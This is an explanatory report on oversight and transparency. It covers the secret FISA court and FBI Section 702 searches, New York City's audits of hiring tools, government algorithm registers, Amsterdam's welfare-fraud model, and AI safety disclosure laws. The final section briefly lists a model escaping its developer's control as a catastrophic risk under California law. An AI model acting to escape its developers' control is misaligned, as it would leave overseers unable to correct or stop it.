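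Warrants would also mean far fewer searches. San Jose's officers ran about 820 a day in late 2025, and no court could review that many applications carefully. Police would lose some useful leads. Soyfer regards the inefficiency as the purpose of a warrant, because it makes officers decide which searches are worth the trouble.

When Reason reported on the Georgia arrests, courts had declined to require warrants for plate searches. But on 1 October 2026, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled in *United States v. Kyle* that an officer had violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches by searching a month of past plate records.

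## The secret court that supervises US intelligence surveillance

Unlike most police officers searching license plate records, American intelligence agencies must ask a judge to approve much of their surveillance inside the United States. But the court meets in secret, and the public reads its opinions months later with passages removed, or not at all. This is a strong form of delegated inspection, because a few people with security clearances examine the overseers and everyone else has to rely on them.

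Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after revelations that the government had spied on political activists. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes how the court works. The Chief Justice of the United States picks its eleven judges from the federal district courts. The judges can approve, limit or end surveillance, and the government must report every breach of the rules that it identifies.

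The court usually hears only the government, since a suspected spy who knew about an application would stop using the phone. Ordinary judges also hear only the government when they approve search warrants, but a suspect who is later charged can challenge the warrant at trial. Such challenges rarely happen with intelligence surveillance. In 2025 the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain information gathered under the 1978 law.

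### Approving the rules instead of each target

For traditional surveillance, the judges consider each target and need probable cause to believe that it is a foreign power or an agent of one. There were about 606 such targets in 2025. Section 702, which Congress added to the law in 2008, gives the judges a different job:

1. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism or foreign governments.
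2. They also submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the messages collected.
3. The court decides whether the rules comply with the law and the Fourth Amendment, taking past breaches into account.
4. If it approves, the agencies choose their own targets for up to a year, and American communications companies must hand over the targets' messages.

The agencies had about 350,000 targets under Section 702 in 2025, and the court did not approve any of them individually. All must be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad. But when a target emails an American, the agencies collect that email too, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can then search for the American by name, address or phone number without a warrant. The FBI can search only material relevant to its own full national security investigations, and in 2025 that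 material came from about 3 per cent of targets.

The judges do sometimes refuse. In February 2025 they rejected the government's first plan for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking because its rules did not adequately protect Americans' information. They approved a revised version in April.

### What secrecy hid before 2013

In June 2013, *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). It required a Verizon company to give the NSA every day the records of all its customers' calls. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

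The court had approved this kind of bulk collection since 2006. The law let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and the judges accepted that everyone's call records could count as relevant because the NSA might need to search them for a suspect's contacts.

Some members of Congress knew about the programme but could not discuss it in public. Three months before the leak, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so, because the facts were classified.

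In 2009 the secret court learned that the NSA had been checking thousands of phone numbers against the records without the required grounds for suspicion, and it tightened its control. But it did not publish a full legal justification for the programme until after the leak. In 2015, after hearing lawyers on both sides, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. The secret court had checked whether the NSA was following the rules, but nobody had appeared before it to argue that the whole programme was unlawful.

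Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Snowden's leak was decisive because it gave the programme's opponents a document to take to court and to Congress.

### Outside advisers, edited opinions and statistics

The 2015 law also provided for outside advisers, known as *amici curiae*, who can argue for privacy or explain technology to the judges. Since 2024 the court has had to appoint at least one whenever it reviews Section 702, unless it finds a reason not to. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, describes one case of their influence, in which advisers warned that checks on foreign travellers could expose information about Americans and the government restricted what the NSA could pass on. The advisers partly fill the gap that the phone records exposed, though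 the court chooses them and they don't represent anyone whose messages the government has read.

The government must also review the court's significant opinions for release. Since 2024 it has had 180 days to do so, and it uses nearly all of them. It released the February 2025 decision on drug trafficking on day 180, and ODNI (2025) published the March 2025 opinion, with redactions, on day 178.

Some members of Congress may now attend the court's hearings, but the Justice Department's procedures stop observers from taking notes and limit what they can tell colleagues. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee objected to these limits in November 2025.

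The third reform was annual statistics, which the director of national intelligence began publishing in 2014. Beginning with the figures for 2021, they have included the FBI's searches for information about Americans.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

The table gives the official counts. The figure for 2021 comes from The Record, and the later ones from ODNI. Each year runs from December to November.

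| Year | Search terms | Change | New rules that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | – | Staff must choose to include Section 702 data; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% | Advance approval for searches about politicians, journalists and religious figures |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% | Penalties for improper searches; lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% | A new law requires advance approval and later audit of every search for an American |
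| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% | None comparable |

These figures count unique search terms, not searches or people. If ten agents search for the same email address, it counts once. A person with ten email addresses and phone numbers could count ten times. "US persons" also include companies. When the FBI runs fifty searches as a batch and one concerns an American, all fifty count.

The counting method has also changed. PCLOB reports 3,171,012 searches in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second, a total of 3,394,053. The table's total is lower, probably because the FBI later removed duplicates, a practice it began with the 2022 figures.

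### Why the number fell

Most of the drop came in mid-2021. Until then, the FBI's system searched Section 702 data unless staff opted out. That summer the FBI changed the system so that staff had to opt in, and the count for the second half of the year was 93 per cent lower than for the first.

The new setting was not the only cause of the drop. Almost all of the 3.2 million searches in the first half came from a few large batches that one user ran to find potential victims of a Russian cyber threat. The total would have dropped sharply once that work ended, even if the FBI had changed nothing. In June, the FBI also began requiring lawyers to approve large batches.

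Publication cannot explain this first drop, because the FBI changed its system before the government had published any annual count of these searches. Publication may have mattered more later. In April 2022 the court wrote an opinion that recorded more than 278,000 improper searches, and the government released it a year later, according to Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. The searches included ones for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. This gave critics in both parties a reason to oppose renewing the law.

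The court's own orders seem to have had less direct effect. It criticised the FBI but kept approving the programme. In 2018 Congress also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal cases. By September 2023 the FBI had never asked for one, though the government had reported a few cases in which the FBI should have.

Internal rules are the most likely immediate cause of the later falls. Staff now have to write a justification and get approval before they search for an American, and the FBI and the Justice Department both audit the search afterward. Justice Department officials told PCLOB that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline may discourage staff from searching. But neither the department nor the FBI has studied the causes systematically.

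The FBI may have adopted such rules to avoid losing Section 702. It introduced penalties in June 2023 and began requiring approval for every batch that September, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew the law. But it had also made important changes in 2021, well before the deadline. In April 2024, Congress made many of the FBI's policies compulsory and extended the law for only two years.

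The count rose by 1,895 in 2025, even though publication, audits and the threat to the law continued. Searches made to meet legal duties to disclose evidence rose from 113 to 1,081, which could account for up to about half of the increase.

Fewer searches are not always better. Some FBI employees feared that colleagues were avoiding searches that could reveal a threat, although their evidence was mostly anecdotal. An outsider can't judge whether the drop was good from the statistics alone, because they don't show which searches the FBI stopped making.

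### Searches that nobody counted

The official counts also left some searches out. From 2014, one of the FBI's main systems had a filter that let staff narrow search results to messages involving a particular person. The FBI treated this as sorting, so the system did not record each use or require staff to justify it.

Justice Department auditors noticed the filter in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that using it was a new search. The FBI switched it off, then restored a version that records each use. The auditors found the problem because they could examine the FBI's systems, but it took them ten years. The public learned of it only when the government released the court's opinion in September 2025.

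The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the reported fall for 2024 is therefore based on incomplete data. PCLOB thinks the harm to privacy was probably minimal, since the filter nearly always showed messages that the first search had already found. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a legal blog post that supports the programme, also treats the issue as a technical matter.

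This defence is reasonable if the first search was for the same American. But if an agent searched for a foreign suspect and then used the filter to pick out one American who had communicated with the suspect, the system would have recorded only the search for the foreigner. The Justice Department accepted that the filter might have produced improper searches and said it had found no sign of any, but without records it had little chance of finding them.

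The missing records also affect the FBI's claim to follow the rules. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's searches were more than 99 per cent compliant, according to *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026). An audit of the year from April 2024 found that 98.66 per cent of searches for Americans were fully compliant. Both figures leave out any search that the FBI had not identified as a search.

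### A ruling that stayed secret

On 17 March 2026 the court issued another opinion on Section 702, this time raising concerns about filters at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to The Washington Times (2026). The American Prospect (2026), citing government talking points that *The New York Times* obtained, reports that the court told the agencies to re-engineer the tools. The court still authorised the programme for another year.

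Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked the administration to publish the opinion by 15 May, but it refused. Wyden could give the details only in a classified letter, which senators and cleared staff could read in a secure office. Senators had more information than in 2013, but voters still could not judge whether "abuses" was a fair description.

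The 180-day limit passed in mid-September, and nearly two weeks later the government still had not released the opinion (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). In November EPIC, a privacy group, sued to obtain it. The publication rule works only if someone can enforce it, because an opinion may embarrass the officials who must release it.

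### An oversight board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was meant to provide a further check. It can examine classified programmes and report on them publicly. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. The board also found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

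The board normally has five members and needs a quorum of three to conduct oversight business. In 2025 President Donald Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The April 2026 report on Section 702 therefore came from the board's staff, without a vote by a quorum. The board had approved starting the project in December 2024, when it still had a quorum.

The report contains much useful detail, including the weaknesses in the FBI's figures. But it also warns that too few searches could endanger national security. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) calls this a notable emphasis for a body that has usually focused on misuse. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that the board was no longer independent or multi-member. The warning may be right, but the board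 had no other member who could have written a dissent.

Two of the dismissed members are challenging their removal. Their lawyer told a federal appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had deliberately made the board independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The Supreme Court expanded the president's power to remove officials earlier that year, which makes their case harder. An inspector whom the president can dismiss at will has a reason to avoid displeasing the president's agencies.

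### Does the court need so much secrecy?

Officials say that publishing more would reveal intelligence sources and methods. A foreign government that knew which accounts or companies the NSA was using could switch to others. Officials also stress how much intelligence they would lose. In 2025, 63 per cent of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained information that the NSA had obtained under Section 702. The articles did not necessarily depend on that information, but Section 702 is clearly an important source.

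Secrecy also protects the people in the records. If the FBI published its search terms, the public could see which Americans it had looked up, including victims of cyberattacks and others who had done nothing wrong. Delegated inspection limits this knowledge to the agencies, the judges and a few auditors.

These are good reasons to hide names and techniques, but weaker reasons to hide how the court interprets the law. Wyden calls such hidden interpretations "secret law". *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a March 2026 speech in which he said that another interpretation, still classified, directly affects Americans' privacy.

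The government has shown that it can publish the court's reasoning without revealing secret techniques. In January 2025 the court refused an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique, and in July the government published the opinion with the technique redacted. But when officials redact opinions, they decide what the public may know about their own conduct. The same problem arises when AI companies redact outside evaluations. Cryptographers have proposed ways for outsiders to check that secret court orders follow the rules without reading them.

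### Surveillance after the law lapsed

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue until March 2027 under existing court authorisations. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target. It has about 350,000 targets, so it would have to drop most of them or find another legal basis.

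The lapse has not yet had much practical effect. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the number of foreign communications collected had not declined substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. But he wanted a quick renewal in case communications companies stopped cooperating.

Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that Clayton, the Attorney General and the director of the Central Intelligence Agency have urged Congress to act before the new Democratic majority takes over in January. Democrats would be more likely to require warrants for searches about Americans. Some senators want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, while reform groups want a separate vote on warrants. If Congress renews the law before the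 government releases the March opinion, the public will not learn what the court objected to until after the vote.

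## Published audits and public registers of algorithms

Employers and government departments also use software to judge people, and they have weaker reasons for secrecy than intelligence agencies. Lawmakers have tried two ways of showing the public how this software works. New York City makes employers publish bias tests of their automated hiring tools. Canada, the Netherlands and some cities publish algorithm registers, which list the automated systems that public bodies use. In both cases, the organisation that uses the software supplies most of the information about it.

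### New York's law on hiring tools

The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates and that replaces human judgment or "substantially" assists it. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) gives employers who use such a tool three main duties:

1. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year.
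2. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.
3. The employer must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

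Employers may keep using a tool that does badly in its audit. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that DCWP's guidance does not require them to act on the results. The law relies on publicity instead. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers are supposed to choose fairer tools because the results will be public.

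### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If 100 women and 100 men apply for a job and the tool selects 30 women and 50 men, the selection rates are 0.3 and 0.5. The impact ratio for women is then 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

American employers often compare this figure with 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a convention in federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. It does not prove discrimination, since the employer may be able to show that the test measures something the job requires, and a ratio above 0.8 does not prove fairness.

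Auditors must calculate ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The table shows four of the fourteen combined groups in a hypothetical example from the city's rules.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
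| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Only the last group falls below 0.8, and if the tool had selected one more of those 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because small groups give unstable results, the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The exemption is statistically sensible, but an auditor could lawfully use it to omit the one figure in the city's own example that would raise concern.

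Many tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This can miss bias among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and they are eight men and two women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

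*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. Two careful auditors could therefore test the same tool and publish different results.

### A search of 391 employers

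For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, a few months after the rules took effect, the students searched for information from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

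Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The results were similar among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, of which 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

The researchers explain why nobody can conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law. They list seven situations that could account for a missing audit or notice, and the table shows how the text of the law applies to each.

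| What the employer may have done | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| Used no automated hiring tool | No |
| Used one without knowing about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| Decided that the law did not cover its tool | Only if it was wrong |
| Used a tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| Had an audit done but kept the results private | Yes, if it used the tool |
| Sent the notice by email or post | No, though it must still publish the audit |
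| Published the material where the students could not find it | Possibly, since the audit summary must be easy to see |

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They could count the employers that had published something, but not those that should have and had not.

The definition of a covered tool causes much of the trouble. Under DCWP's rules, the law applies if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview is not covered. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Applicants cannot tell which one, because they cannot see how much weight each employer gives the score.

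Employers used this freedom. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had warned that the draft rules defined hiring tools too narrowly. Some of the institute's researchers later worked on the Cornell study, so the two criticisms are not entirely independent.

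Bentham suspected that anyone who objected to opening a prison to visitors had something to hide. In New York, an employer that publishes no audit may be hiding a biased algorithm, or may not be using an algorithm.

### Why an employer might keep an audit private

The published audits were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Most hiring tools may meet the 0.8 standard, but employers may also publish good results and withhold bad ones.

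The researchers thought selective publication more likely. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8 for some group. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when asked about the removal, and may have stopped using the tool. Auditors also have a commercial interest in saying that tools need auditing. The evidence for selective publication is suggestive, but it comes from a small market in its first months.

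Employers had a motive to ignore the law, because obeying it could cost them more. If the city counted one violation a day, a year of fines at $1,500 each would total at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

This risk has since grown under state law and shrunk under federal law. In December 2025, New York State expressly recognised discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, even where the employer did not intend to discriminate. Earlier that year, President Trump had told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The state law gives employers more reason to replace a biased tool, but also more reason not to publish proof that they have one.

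Even when employers published honestly, it did little for job seekers. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found neither. None of the reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even a reader who understood them could not tell whether a human recruiter would be fairer, because employers do not have to publish impact ratios for their recruiters. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer usually does not have to provide one.

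The researchers suggest that the law cover every tool that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer says it uses the score. They also want employers to file audits in one public place, and suggest that the law could set a minimum impact ratio. The first change would do most to make the absence of a published audit informative, because an employer could no longer escape the law by describing its own decisions differently. The researchers saw one sign that the law was affecting behaviour, when a company told them it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere.

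### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a report published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The number of complaints was a poor measure of whether employers were obeying the law, because applicants often don't know that software has scored them. Those who did complain might not have reached DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75 per cent of them.

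DCWP had also checked the published material of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. These are not confirmed violations, and several could involve the same company. But since the sample was the same, the difference must come from how each team checked it. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

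The department had never been well equipped for the job. It testified publicly that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the city administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to make up for this.

In the Comptroller's audit, delegated inspection exposed a failure that open inspection had not. Anyone could have read the 32 companies' web pages, but few people had the skill or the time to check them against the law. The auditors could also examine DCWP's procedures, which the public could not see. DCWP agreed to carry out most of their recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools.

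### The law in late 2026

Local Law 144 remains in force, and the city now has more capacity to enforce it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Commissioner Sam Levine, who took over DCWP early in the year, has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450. Three city agencies have issued a policy statement on AI enforcement, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

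This should help with the lack of expertise, but the definition that lets employers exempt themselves has not changed. The commissioner can issue subpoenas in consumer protection cases. A similar demand for an employer's hiring records could show how much weight the employer gave a score, which the public cannot find out.

The department's largest recent case suggests another way around the problem. In September 2026 it announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. The settlement lets workers send information about their trips directly to the department's analysts, who can look for violations without relying only on the company's account. Rejected job applicants could not help in quite the same way, because none of them knows how the tool scored the others. But reports from many applicants might at least show the department which employers were using such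 tools.

Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about automated tools but does not require bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois has required notices since January 2026 and also prohibits using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. New York City's law has no such prohibition, but without audits, a rejected applicant in Illinois may struggle to show that an employer has violated it.

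### What public registers contain

New York City also publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools that its agencies use. In August 2026, state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State New York (2026). The city replied that its latest list contained a record number of tools. A longer list could mean that agencies are more open, or only that they are using more software.

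Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. By 2024, an international count had found 69 active registers and similar databases. The European Union's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go in a section that the public cannot see.

Canada released its first government-wide register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems on it. They counted how the entries described each system's users, developer, data and stage of development. They then read the descriptions for information about the software's part in decisions, the organisation around it, and the judgment left to staff.

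About 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees, and many of them summarised documents, translated text or searched files. About a fifth used personal information, and almost a quarter of entries did not specify what data the system used. Outside suppliers had built 38 per cent of the systems, including 46 by Microsoft. This is useful information about how the government works and which companies it depends on.

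The entries contain much less information about how officials use the software. One border agency system, called Fuzzy Search, flags travellers and goods that may be high-risk, using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. The register has little information about what officers do with a flag. They might treat it as a hint or be obliged to act on it, and a traveller would need to know which in order to challenge a decision. Entries also rarely describe how staff learn to use a system or spot its mistakes. Many cover sorting and summarising tasks, which software can easily get wrong, but don't mention errors.

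Some important software may be missing from the register. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, and critics have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues could not find it on the register under that name. They say the department may have left it out or listed it under a different name.

Only 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear on the register. The others may have no AI systems or may not have reported them, which leaves much the same ambiguity as in New York. The researchers studied only the register, so they cannot say whether staff receive training that the entries don't mention.

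### Empty fields in Germany

Germany has no single federal register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) examines the two closest substitutes. The *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), or MaKI, covers the public administration. *Plattform Lernende Systeme* lists 1,305 AI projects, mainly from research and industry.

The researchers made a checklist from a detailed proposal for a national register, which the campaign group AlgorithmWatch published in 2025. They marked each item as present, partly present, absent or impossible for an outsider to check. The method is easy to repeat, but as the researchers point out, a count of the results would give a missing logo the same weight as a missing assessment of how a system affects people's fundamental rights.

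Both platforms named systems and explained their purpose reasonably well, but described risks badly. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation examines how its use of personal data could harm people. These fields were empty, without explanation, for every system the researchers analysed. The other platform has no such fields. Neither platform lets the public comment on a particular entry or report a mistake in it.

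Reporting to MaKI is voluntary. The register opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in use, and by May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and 205 others that were planned, in development or retired. The researchers found no entries from the federal criminal police or the federal police, despite what they call credible reports that law enforcement uses AI. The example they cite concerns a state police force, so it does not show that either federal force had systems to list, and the public cannot tell from a voluntary register whether they did.

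Governments may be more willing to register minor systems than important ones. Cath and Jansen (2022), as discussed by Peljto and colleagues, found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial municipal tasks and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Developers of the most capable AI models could be similarly selective when they describe their own safety work under disclosure laws.

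### Who uses the registers

The best evidence on the readers of registers comes from the Netherlands. Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of Dutch registers, as Peljto and colleagues summarise it, found that regulators and campaign groups considered the published information of limited use. Ordinary citizens are unlikely to get more from it than these professionals do. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

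But Nieuwenhuizen found that registers could do some good inside government. To fill in an entry, civil servants had to consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Case studies of six Dutch public organisations reported similar benefits. One of the Canadian government's stated aims for its register was to stop departments from building the same thing twice, and several have adopted or adapted a chatbot first built by the broadcasting regulator.

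This defence of registers is plausible. The governors of Bethlem had reason to keep the building presentable for visitors who were not there to inspect it, and a civil servant may likewise think harder about a form that a journalist could read. The New York law may have had a similar effect. The Cornell researchers thought it was most likely to change hiring by making employers stop and discuss what their tools do.

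Internal reflection is a limited safeguard, however. It cannot help where an agency registers nothing, and an official can write a good justification for a bad system. A department could also get most of the benefit by having a competent colleague review a private form. Publication adds something only if officials believe someone outside might read the entry and cause them trouble.

A survey of European registers recommended making registration compulsory and requiring public bodies to explain any field they leave empty. The second proposal is particularly useful because it gives readers something to check. An unexplained blank in MaKI could mean that an agency never assessed a system, or assessed it and kept the results private. If the agency had to write "we have not done this assessment", a court or a newspaper could use that admission.

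### Why seeing may not bring understanding

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford questioned the faith in disclosure behind such schemes in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argued that people often assume that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it, and that anyone who understands it can control it, but neither is guaranteed.

"Seeing without Knowing" lists ten limits to transparency, several of which apply to published audits and registers. Disclosure may achieve nothing if nobody has the power to make an organisation respond. In New York, a job seeker who found an impact ratio of 0.6 could decide not to apply, but could not make the employer change its tool. Disclosure can also leave individuals to find, interpret and act on technical information by themselves. Descriptions can also go out of date as systems change. A New York audit can be nearly a year old when an employer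 relies on it, and the supplier may have updated the software since.

Ananny and Crawford recommended looking across a whole system, including its staff, rules and institutions, as well as inside the software. They did not conclude that organisations should keep their algorithms secret. Someone with the complete code of Canada's Fuzzy Search could work out why it had flagged a traveller, but not whether officers searched everyone it flagged, or whether a supervisor criticised officers who ignored its flags.

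The Comptroller's audit supports part of their argument but also shows that it is easily overstated. DCWP learned almost nothing from the companies' published material, while the Comptroller's staff learned a good deal from the same companies. Disclosure led to understanding once its readers had enough skill and a clear standard. This suggests that published audits should be written for regulators, journalists and specialist campaign groups, with a short plain summary for everyone else.

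### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam later gave journalists much deeper access to the kind of system that its early register had left out. The city had built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for staff to investigate for possible errors or fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an account of it in June 2025. The city let the reporters examine several versions of the model and data on how it had performed with real applicants.

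Officials had tried hard to make the model fair. They gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, deliberately leaving out nationality and sex. They consulted outside experts and tested for bias before using the model on live applications. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers adjusted the weight given to different cases in the training data, and the difference shrank.

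When the city then tried the model on new applications in 2023, it was biased in another direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

A typical register entry would have revealed very little of this. It might have listed the model's 15 inputs, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that a model that didn't use nationality or sex would treat everyone alike. A single published audit could also have misled people, because the adjusted model looked fair until the city tried it on new applicants. The reporters could explain the failure because they could compare versions of the model and see its results in use. They also talked to the people around it, including members of a council representing welfare recipients, which had opposed the project from an early stage.

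The city had already stopped the model after its own trial, so the journalists did not bring it to an end, but their work helped other governments and the public learn from the failure. That work depended on Amsterdam's willingness to discuss a failed project. A city that wanted to keep its model running could have refused them access.

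## Laws that open AI companies' safety records

Developers of the most capable AI models, like the agencies that fill in algorithm registers, used to choose what to reveal about their own systems. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety test results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports such tests. California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosure, although much of it goes only to officials.

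The two American laws cover "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of these models have had duties under EU law since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can meet them.

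### Who may see what

The table separates four kinds of access. The California column follows the text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The New York column mostly follows National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | Safety framework; summaries of risk tests for each new model | Much the same | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to address systemic risk |
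| **Regulator only** | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports within 72 hours; similar quarterly summaries | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days; under the code, full safety frameworks and model reports |
| **Whistleblowers** | Safety staff may report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to certain officials and managers | No special protection in the Act; general labour law applies | Workers may report breaches to authorities, and sometimes to the press |
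| **Stays inside** | Full test results, logs and unredacted documents | Much the same | Logs and other material that the regulator does not request |

A safety framework describes how a company tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. SB 53 (California's AI safety law) counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

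California gives the public more safety information than the EU does, but its regulator receives less. Companies that sign the EU's code send their full safety documents to the EU's AI Office, while California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries of companies' findings about their internal use of models.

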